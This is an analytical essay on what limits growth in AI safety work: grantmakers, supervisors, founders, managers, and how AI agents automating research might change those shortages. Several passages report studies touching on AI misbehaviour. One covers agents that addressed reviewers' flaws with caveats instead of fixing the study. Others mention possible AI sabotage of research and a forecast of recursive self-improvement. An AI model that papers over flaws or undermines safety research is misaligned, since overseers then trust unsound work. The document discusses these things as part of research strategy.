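Funders could get more from the grantmakers they have by deciding faster, but they might miss good projects. *SFF is very suboptimal*, by a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, describes an instruction to spend an hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and rating each from 0 to 4, which allows 18 to 24 seconds for each. This was only a first sift, and the recommender chose it as an unusually clear example, but a promising project with a poorly written opening would have had little chance.

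Whether funders should decide quickly depends on how much less a grant achieves if it is made later. Suppose careful decisions take a year longer than quick ones, which achieve 70% as much per dollar before accounting for the delay. Careful decisions are still better if a year's delay reduces a grant's value by 20%, leaving 80%, but worse if it reduces the value by 40%, leaving 60%. People who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years should therefore tolerate more mistakes in grantmaking than people who expect them in decades.

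*What's wrong with grantmaking* suggests dividing up the work instead. At present an applicant has to identify a gap, design a project and volunteer to run it, and a grantmaker has to judge all three at once. If specialists chose the gaps and planned the projects, grantmakers would only need to judge whether a particular person could carry out the plan. This should save time on projects that someone can specify in advance, such as a scorecard of AI companies. It suits research less well, because the person with the best idea for a project is often the one who should run it.

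#### One dominant employer

Coefficient Giving is so large that its hiring affects the whole field. The number of its programme staff working on catastrophic risks roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022, then multiplied by another 2 to 2.5 by the end of 2025, or 26% to 36% a year. The former grantmaker thought it had probably hired too slowly. Slow hiring at one funder would matter much less if ten funders of equal size shared the work.

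Coefficient Giving has also been unclear about whom it wants to hire. The former grantmaker thought the scarce people were those with perhaps six or more years of experience who could manage others. The team head disagreed and named several colleagues who had joined during or soon after university. A reader pointed out that all of them had been to Harvard or Oxford. The team head also said that the team could take only so many beginners before it needed more experienced managers, so its shortage of grantmakers is partly a shortage of supervisors.

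### Too few supervisors

The main evidence about supervision in research comes from 23 interviews that John Teichman carried out for MATS in late 2025. The interviewees were chosen according to MATS's understanding of the field and came from AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Most of the interviews were about technical work, so the findings on policy jobs are based on fewer people. The resulting report summarises impressions and doesn't say how many interviewees held each view.

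Its main finding is that organisations lack senior people who can supervise others. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, even when there is money to hire more. Employers therefore look for people who need very little guidance and can contribute immediately.

To see why, imagine a team whose senior researchers can spare 20 hours a week for supervision. It has three kinds of applicant.

| Applicant | Supervision needed each week | Output each week |
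|---|---|---|
| Gifted beginner | 10 hours | 10 units |
| Capable junior | 5 hours | 7 units |
| Independent researcher | 1 hour | 6 units |

If the team can afford only two salaries, it should hire two gifted beginners, who will produce 20 units between them. If it can afford any number of people, supervision runs out first, and the team should prefer whoever produces the most per hour of it. The independent researcher produces six units per hour of supervision, the capable junior 1.4 and the gifted beginner one. If only two independent researchers apply, the team should hire both and then three capable juniors, who use 15 of the remaining 18 hours. It should turn away the gifted beginners, although each would produce more than anyone it hires.

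An organisation's hiring choices therefore suggest what it lacks. One that is short of money should hire the most productive people it can get, while one that is short of supervision should hire the most independent. The employers MATS interviewed described hiring for independence. Hiring mistakes also do them more harm, since someone who seemed to need an hour of supervision a week but turns out to need ten will use up half of the team's supervision. This explains why these employers gave so much weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a recommendation from a trusted colleague.

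Supervision wasn't the limit everywhere. Some large organisations had senior staff with time to supervise more people, but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount rules. Neither more donations nor more supervisors would help these organisations.

#### What employers wanted in 2024

MATS had done a similar study in the winter and spring of 2024, in which yams (a username), Jones and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews of 30 minutes to two hours. They sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Connectors develop new ideas that link theory to experiments, and use those ideas to choose research directions. Amplifiers know enough about research to follow it, but are most useful as managers and communicators.

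| Employer or setting | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The main limit depended on an organisation's size. Organisations with fewer than 10 staff were generally short of money, and their founders could manage everyone. Those approaching 20 people badly needed managers. Funders of independent researchers thought they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more of them to work on established questions.

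Between the two studies, the emphasis moved from people who run experiments to people who can supervise them. The change may well be real, since fellowships had meanwhile added many more juniors. But MATS asked different people in each study and didn't count the answers in either, so the difference in samples could also explain the result. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS said it hadn't formally checked but thought they were broadly right.

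Both studies describe what employers want, which can differ from what the field needs. Most small organisations grow around one person's ideas and have little use for someone with a rival plan. An interviewee in 2024 said of another "big ideas" person that "The ideas would have to be really good". If the field lacked people to open up new lines of research, these employers' job advertisements wouldn't show it. MATS similarly suggested in 2025 that training people to set research agendas might be more valuable to the field than training people to work on existing ones, though employers mostly asked for people to work on existing agendas.

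### The supervisors MATS turned away

MATS accepted only 27% of those who volunteered as mentors for winter 2026, which seems odd if the field lacks supervisors. *AI safety undervalues founders* reports that mentor applications were also growing by 50% a year.

If MATS rejected the other mentors because fellows would learn little from them, good supervision is scarce. But if it had simply run out of stipends, desks or staff, the limit was money or its own capacity. We can't tell which from the acceptance rate. MATS could settle this by saying how many of the rejected mentors it would have taken with twice the budget.

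It may also have judged some mentors by their choice of problem. One critic claimed that the programme had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment. Kidd said in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders* that the critic meant two people, that both did important research, and that one had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a fellow. A committee that included experts had advised on the decision. Someone who agrees with the critic about which problems matter could still conclude that the field wastes good supervisors.

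A good fellowship mentor doesn't necessarily ease an employer's shortage of supervisors. The mentor gets a motivated assistant for ten weeks, while MATS pays the stipend and handles the administration. An employer needs someone to stay responsible for a junior's work for years, including when it goes badly, and many people who would happily mentor a fellow wouldn't take that on. So the 27% is little help in estimating how many people research organisations could properly supervise.

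### Founders and managers

A founder can create jobs for many other people, including supervisors. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argues that the field gives researchers more status, better pay and better access to advisers than it gives founders, so potential founders do research or go elsewhere. He also thinks that the people who worry most about AI tend to be cautious and theoretical, while starting an organisation suits people who take risks. Funders have made matters worse by sometimes deliberately holding back young organisations. He wants them to invite proposals for new organisations and publish examples of the kinds they want.

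He acknowledges that he has less support for these opinions than he would like, and that as a founder he has a stake in the conclusion. He also names ChatGPT as a co-author.

The longest criticism came from someone with grantmaking experience, who argued that if the aim is simply to employ more people, new founders aren't necessary because large organisations such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind can already hire a great many. The critic thought much of that hiring would be bad for the world. Since a safety non-profit has no customers to show whether its work is good, the critic wanted founders to demonstrate their judgement by writing in public first, or to spend a long time with a mentor who had done so.

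Another commenter thought that funders, AI companies and the opinions of people in the San Francisco Bay Area take the place of customers, and could steer a founder towards work that looks impressive. A third argued that safety founders should avoid risk. Investors like bold founders because investors can lose only what they put in, but a harmful safety organisation could do damage far beyond its own budget.

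Kidd replied that good founders don't need to write for forums, though those who lead research organisations should often lead research papers. He had counted about 150 organisations that promote AI safety, and knew of only two companies with roots in the field that sell training environments to AI developers, which is the kind of outcome the critic feared. The main objection remains, however, because an organisation can avoid doing harm and still take five good people away from more useful work.

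One comment supporting Kidd argues that a new employee adds only the difference between them and the next-best candidate, whereas an organisation might never exist without its founder. But most of its staff would have worked elsewhere, and a founder who leaves a post supervising four juniors leaves them without a supervisor. A new organisation adds most when it employs people whom no existing group can use, or works on something that everyone else is neglecting.

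#### Managing other people's research

Research managers could relieve supervisors more directly. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, based mainly on a conversation with Kidd, describes a shortage of research managers and of executives who have run teams of 30 or more. A research manager needs some familiarity with the research but doesn't have to be a great researcher. People who have managed projects or coached executives can do well in the role.

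Suppose a junior researcher needs five hours of attention a week, two of which go on planning, coordination and personal problems. Three senior researchers who can each spare 15 hours a week can supervise nine juniors. If one manager takes over those two hours for each junior, the same researchers can supervise 15 juniors, six more than before, and the manager spends 30 hours a week on them. This works only if the tasks can be separated, which is easier on a project with a settled plan than on one where any delay might mean the research question is wrong.

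By 2026 some people thought a shortage of non-researchers had become the tightest limit. Kairos argued in April that the biggest gap was in generalists, people who can run operations, programmes and new projects, and that this gap was keeping the field from absorbing large amounts of money. Kairos later raised $50 million, more than the whole of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, to build programmes for recruiting and training people, so it too has an interest in that conclusion.

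Such people are plentiful outside AI safety. yams and colleagues found that organisations often succeeded in hiring managers with little experience of the field. MATS hires only about 2% of applicants for operations jobs, and Kidd thinks many of these jobs, such as finance, legal work and human resources, don't require deep commitment to AI safety. Employers are pickier about jobs that involve leadership or independent work.

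Experienced people trying to enter the field describe another obstacle, the hiring process itself. One set of 25 interviews included 18 with professionals making the move, who averaged about 15 years of experience. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Several thought that interviewers didn't know how to judge work done elsewhere and looked instead for signs that they belonged to the community. One employer said that each hiring round routinely had at least 20 applicants who seemed qualified to go further. Most of the professionals had volunteered after reading an earlier article about how hard it is to get in, so the interviews probably overstate the problem. Other employers said that candidates with impressive records did badly in work tests. Still, if these accounts are typical, some organisations lack managers partly because they can't recognise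 good candidates for the job.

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* recommends inviting experienced people directly. Fellowships suit beginners, since few established professionals will leave a job and take a large pay cut for three uncertain months. It instead proposes a weekend workshop for people with outstanding records, then a grant to cover the career change, then help finding a co-founder. The organisers of one such event, Praxis, used tournament results to choose successful competitive debaters. A commenter doubted that a week's reading and a weekend would be enough preparation for many roles, and thought that some difficulty in entering the field helps select for commitment. The plan seems most promising for operations jobs, where a newcomer can learn the field while doing familiar work.

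### How the limits affect each other

Money can buy more supervision, but only slowly. A funder can pay experienced researchers to leave other fields, hire managers to support existing supervisors, or pay for training. Recruiting from other fields is the quickest option, but AI companies are bidding for many of the same people, and a machine learning researcher may need a year or more to learn which safety questions are worth asking.

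Training takes longer to expand because future supervisors must first be trained as juniors. Suppose each senior researcher takes on one junior a year, training lasts four years, and half of the juniors become senior researchers. If no seniors leave, the number of seniors will eventually grow by about 25% a year, and each will supervise about three juniors at any time. Shortening training to three years would alone raise the growth rate to about 30%, and raising the share who become senior to three-quarters would alone raise it to 32%. Taking on two juniors a year would raise it to 38%, but each senior would then have about five juniors, and the quality of supervision might suffer.

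Selective hiring makes this worse. A team that takes only people who can already work independently gets more done this year, but if every team in the example stopped taking juniors for a year, there would be no new senior researchers four years later. Each team has a reason to leave training to others, because the team that trains a researcher does the work and the researcher can then leave for an AI company. Funders can correct this by paying for supervision as well as salaries. Fellowships already do this, but only for months.

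The other shortages are connected in similar ways. A senior researcher who becomes a grantmaker or founder stops supervising, at least for a while. One grantmaker gave this as a reason for hiring young people, because the field can lose more than it gains by moving an experienced person into grantmaking. But a grantmaker with time to search can find founders the field doesn't know. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that much of Coefficient Giving's success in creating new organisations has come from people outside its immediate networks.

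So a funder can't just spend everything on the worst shortage. If it hires grantmakers without more supervisors in the field, they may fund organisations that compete for the same senior staff. Funding more fellows without more supervisors adds to the number of juniors whom employers turn away. Paying for research managers and longer training seems the safest choice, because it makes the other kinds of spending more useful. But the case for it rests mostly on interviews, and nobody has published a comparison of what each kind of spending achieved.

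### Evidence that could rank the limits

The best evidence would come from organisations that receive unexpectedly large grants. We would expect those that lacked money to hire good people within months, and those that lacked supervision to leave posts unfilled, raise salaries or build up reserves. A funder like Coefficient Giving must already have records of dozens of such cases.

Funders could also publish how much money they failed to spend each year, how long applications waited, and how many they rejected for lack of time to assess them. Outsiders now have to rely on a former employee's memory for this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's estimates of what another dollar would do are a good model, and they would be more useful if other funders made their own for the same organisations.

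Interviewers could ask every employer to choose between $500,000 in unrestricted funding, a research manager, and two newly trained juniors, with each option costing the same in total. An employer that says it lacks supervisors but chooses the money may hope to hire supervisors with it, so interviewers would need to ask how it would spend the money and how soon. The answers would still be opinions, but employers would be comparing options at the same price, which neither of MATS's studies asked them to do.

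Better evidence is particularly important because much of what is public comes from a few connected organisations, which may be repeating one another when they agree. MATS carried out both interview studies. Kidd, who runs MATS, helped with both, made the case for founders and was the main source for 80,000 Hours' list of overlooked jobs. The warnings about grantmakers come largely from present and former staff of Coefficient Giving, which is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and also a donor to MATS. The 80,000 Hours review of grantmaking careers includes interviews with Coefficient Giving staff.

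They also tend to find that the field lacks whatever they provide or are trying to hire. They may be right, since people notice the shortages that affect their own work. MATS's finding about supervisors deserves a little more trust than the others, because MATS mainly trains newcomers and it would have been more convenient for it to report a shortage of them. A survey that included employers who neither hire MATS fellows nor take Coefficient Giving's money would show whether those employers face the same limits.

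## Does automated research make good researchers less scarce?

AI systems now search the literature, write code and run experiments, which is much of what employers hire junior researchers to do. If AI agents do this well and cheaply, they reduce the need for juniors, an effect economists call substitution. But someone still has to choose the questions and check the results, and cheaper experiments mean more results to check. That makes people with good judgement more valuable, an effect called complementarity.

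### Replacing juniors or equipping them

The invented field used earlier to define a binding constraint had 100 juniors, 10 seniors and an output of L^0.6 × S^0.4. If it acquires AI agents that do the work of another 300 juniors, output rises from 39.8 to 91.5. One more junior then adds 43% less than before, while one more senior adds 2.3 times as much. At the margin, a senior is worth 27 juniors, up from 6.7.

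Suppose instead that AI is a tool that makes each of the 100 juniors four times as productive. Output rises by the same amount, but an extra junior and an extra senior each add 2.3 times as much as before. The effect on juniors therefore depends on whether the agents can work without them.

The formula also assumes that more experiments can partly make up for a lack of judgement. In a LessWrong post about productivity at Anthropic, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considered the opposite extreme, in which code is useless without a fixed amount of other work. If that other work takes half of a researcher's time, even instant coding can only double their output. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit, because Claude, its AI model, now writes code faster than people can review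 it.

### Research that a benchmark can score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well AI agents do alignment research when success is easy to measure. It covered ten familiar ways models misbehave, such as deceiving people or agreeing with a user's mistakes. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score from several benchmarks (standard tests). The agents could read one another's results. On all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

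The study also asked 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The researchers earned $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours, although the agents' figure leaves out the cost of the chips.

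Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the people could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas for each problem. If all the methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best of 150 would score about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four about one. They also acknowledge that researchers at the leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better.

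Even so, agents that can try 150 methods in two days are strong competition for someone whose job is to try methods. In another test, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Humans were apparently needed only to decide which failures mattered and how to measure them.

### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same model a harder task. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that a model is given unfamiliar data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a supply of chips. One of the original paper's authors then graded the result.

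The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines. In a survey beforehand, nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the agents abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests, and when AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, they mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the study. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The authors scored the agents' papers two and one out of six, both clear rejections. When Kirgis and colleagues tried one of the questions again with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same way, except that it used up its budget in just over two days.

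Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The study also lacks a comparison with a person attempting the same task in six days. The original authors had worked for months, and a new research fellow might also have produced something they would reject. So the study is good evidence that agents can't yet replace a strong research team, but it doesn't show that they are worse than the juniors they might replace.

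Both studies relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, so the different results probably come from differences in the tasks. The agents did well when they had a numerical measure of their progress, and badly when they had to judge it for themselves.

That boundary may be moving. The news site gentic.news reports that Anthropic compared its models' suggestions for the next step in a research session with the step a human researcher chose. The best model's suggestion was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But a model could suggest good next steps and still fail to detect that the whole project is a dead end, which is roughly what happened in the two case studies.

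In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect checking to stay scarce. They argue that even if AI systems don't deliberately sabotage research, automated research on questions that are hard to supervise could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that a model was safe.

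The amount of work makes this worse. A senior researcher who spent an hour on each of 150 methods would need nearly four weeks to review what five agents produce in two days. Unless a good benchmark lets the researcher look at only the top few, somebody has to decide which results deserve attention, and they may choose a persuasive but mistaken result over a sound one.

### How much research AI does at Anthropic

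In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of it fully autonomously.

To build the index, Anthropic extracted about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The 26% figure covers Anthropic's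 AI development in general, so the share for safety research could be quite different. Tasks that Claude leads also still need a supervisor, so 26% is not the share of staff Anthropic could do without.

An outside assessment followed on 5 November from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, after 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with considerable uncertainty. But people were still in charge and mostly used AI as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That is closer to the version of the example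 in which AI makes juniors more valuable.

Anthropic's staff thought the effect on their own work was much larger. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May. If the twelvefold figure and METR's estimate were both right, AI would be speeding up only about half of the work that determines Anthropic's pace, and the other half would be limiting its overall speed-up. It is more likely that the staff overestimated how much AI helped them.

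Outsiders can't check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions by arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster.

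Faster development also gives safety researchers more to do, because each new model needs testing and old results go out of date sooner. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research could fall behind because some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so testing a remedy would take far longer than the 30 minutes of training in their experiment. AI could therefore make every safety researcher more productive and still leave the field with a worse shortage than it has now.

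### What employers expect

The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work. They expected research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems to matter more. Most of the technical organisations thought that people who create new research directions would become more valuable within two years. The large AI companies still wanted people who run experiments quickly, but admitted that AI would largely take over that work in a few years.

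These employers also found that senior engineers benefited more from AI tools than juniors did. Seniors noticed and corrected badly designed generated code, while juniors often accepted it and built software that someone later had to rewrite. So AI tools can widen the gap between them.

However, the host of The Cognitive Revolution points out in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with Kidd, that AI coding agents also make it easier for people with little engineering experience to do research. A philosopher or policy specialist with a good idea may no longer need an engineer to test it. The interviews also record only what employers expected, and they took place before the 2026 studies of automated research.

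### How much time is left

The LessWrong critic thought that top researchers take five to ten years to emerge. On that estimate, a newcomer who starts in early 2027 would stand out between 2032 and 2037. Whether the wait makes sense depends on how soon AI transforms research.

After METR's assessment came out, Zvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (AI that develops its own successors without people) less than a year away, though the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. Kidd gave a slower forecast in the podcast, recorded around the start of 2026. He said MATS plans around a median of 2033, taken from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when an AI system will pass a demanding two-hour test of whether judges can tell it from a person. Kidd put the chance of this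 happening by 2028 at about 20%.

The forecasts concern different events, and neither event would necessarily make human researchers useless. But if safety research has to be finished by the forecast date, the critic's newcomers would be recognised years too late on the fast forecast, and the quickest of them would have about a year and a half left on the slower one. A plan that waits at least five years to identify the best people therefore works only if the deadline is considerably later than 2033. The staged plan described earlier, in which funders decide whom to keep after two years, would leave more than four years after that decision on the slower forecast.

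The time available also affects what a funder should buy. Suppose $300,000 a year can pay for any of the following:

- Three juniors, who add nothing in their first year once their supervision is counted, and half a unit of research each in each of the next three years. The funder then keeps only the best one, who produces four units a year.
- One experienced machine learning researcher, who spends a year learning which safety questions matter and then produces three units a year.
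- Computing power for existing researchers, which adds 1.5 units a year from the start.

| Time left | Juniors | Experienced recruit | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (fast forecast) | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 6.5 years (slower forecast) | 14.5 | 16.5 | 9.8 |
| 15 years | 48.5 | 42 | 22.5 |

With these invented numbers, computing power is the best choice for periods under two years, the experienced recruit for two to eight and a half years, and the juniors after that. Different assumptions would change these cutoffs. For example, if agents keep improving, each dollar of computing power will buy more research every year, and juniors may never catch up. Someone who has already finished a fellowship could be useful much sooner than the juniors in the example.

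A funder who doesn't know which forecast to believe shouldn't just plan for the middle one. Trained researchers aren't available at short notice, as computing power usually is, which is a reason to start training some people now. But Kidd thinks AI would be more dangerous if it arrived early, because there would be less time to prepare. If so, a funder should give the fast forecast more weight than its probability alone justifies.

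Short forecasts don't rule out slow research topics either. Kidd argues that AI labour might compress decades of technical work into much less time, and that the better people understand a topic beforehand, the easier it will be to hand over to AI systems. On this view, a junior researcher who clarifies a neglected question could be useful even if AI systems eventually answer it. Kidd acknowledges that a strong camp thinks handing over the work will never succeed, because an AI system capable enough to help would already be dangerous.

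### Fewer juniors now, fewer seniors later

If employers stop hiring juniors because agents are cheaper, the field may later have too few people able to direct those agents. In the earlier training example, the number of seniors eventually grew by 25% a year. If each senior took on a junior every two years instead of every year, growth would eventually fall to about 16%.

Training lasts four years in that example, so if employers halved their junior intake at the end of 2026, the field would have no fewer seniors until late 2030. On the fast forecast, employers would lose nothing. On the slower one, they would be short of seniors for the last two and a half years, when there might be a great deal of automated research to check. The argument for keeping junior posts is much stronger for people who expect slow progress.

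Automation might also train juniors faster. A fellow who needs three months for one project sees the consequences of very few research decisions. With agents running the experiments, the same fellow might complete five projects in that time and learn which of their hunches were right. Their mentor would have more decisions to judge them by, so it might not take five years to recognise a top researcher. But juniors who accept AI output uncritically may complete many projects without learning much. A fellowship could test this by asking some fellows to do their first experiments without agents, then comparing how well they and the other fellows spot planted errors.

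### Is computing power the tighter limit?

Computing power doesn't seem to be the main limit on the research in either study. Chen and colleagues' agents trained small models on single chips. Running one agent all year at $4 an hour costs about $35,000 in model fees, less than most research salaries. Kirgis and colleagues' first agents didn't use up the money they had, and their reviewers complained more about poor choices than about too few experiments.

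Research on larger models or on failures that take days to appear would need far more computing power. During one week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its research computing power to safety, and about 12% of the computing power it used for AI-driven research. Anthropic called these estimates conservative and warned that some safety work depends more on human expertise. But as agents do more of the work, the share of computing power a company gives to safety will become a better guide to how much safety research it does. A company could double that share without hiring anyone if its existing staff could check the results.

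A shortage of computing power could also slow AI development as a whole, which would give people more time to train. Anthropic thinks shortages of chips or energy are unlikely to stall progress, according to The Decoder. METR saw no sign that Anthropic would face a major bottleneck in the following 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this.

Outside the companies, access to the best models may be a tighter limit than computing power. Anthropic hasn't released the models behind its recent acceleration. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test the company's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's ability to do frontier AI research. A funder can pay for chips and model fees, but only the companies can decide whether to give independent safety researchers agents as capable as their own.
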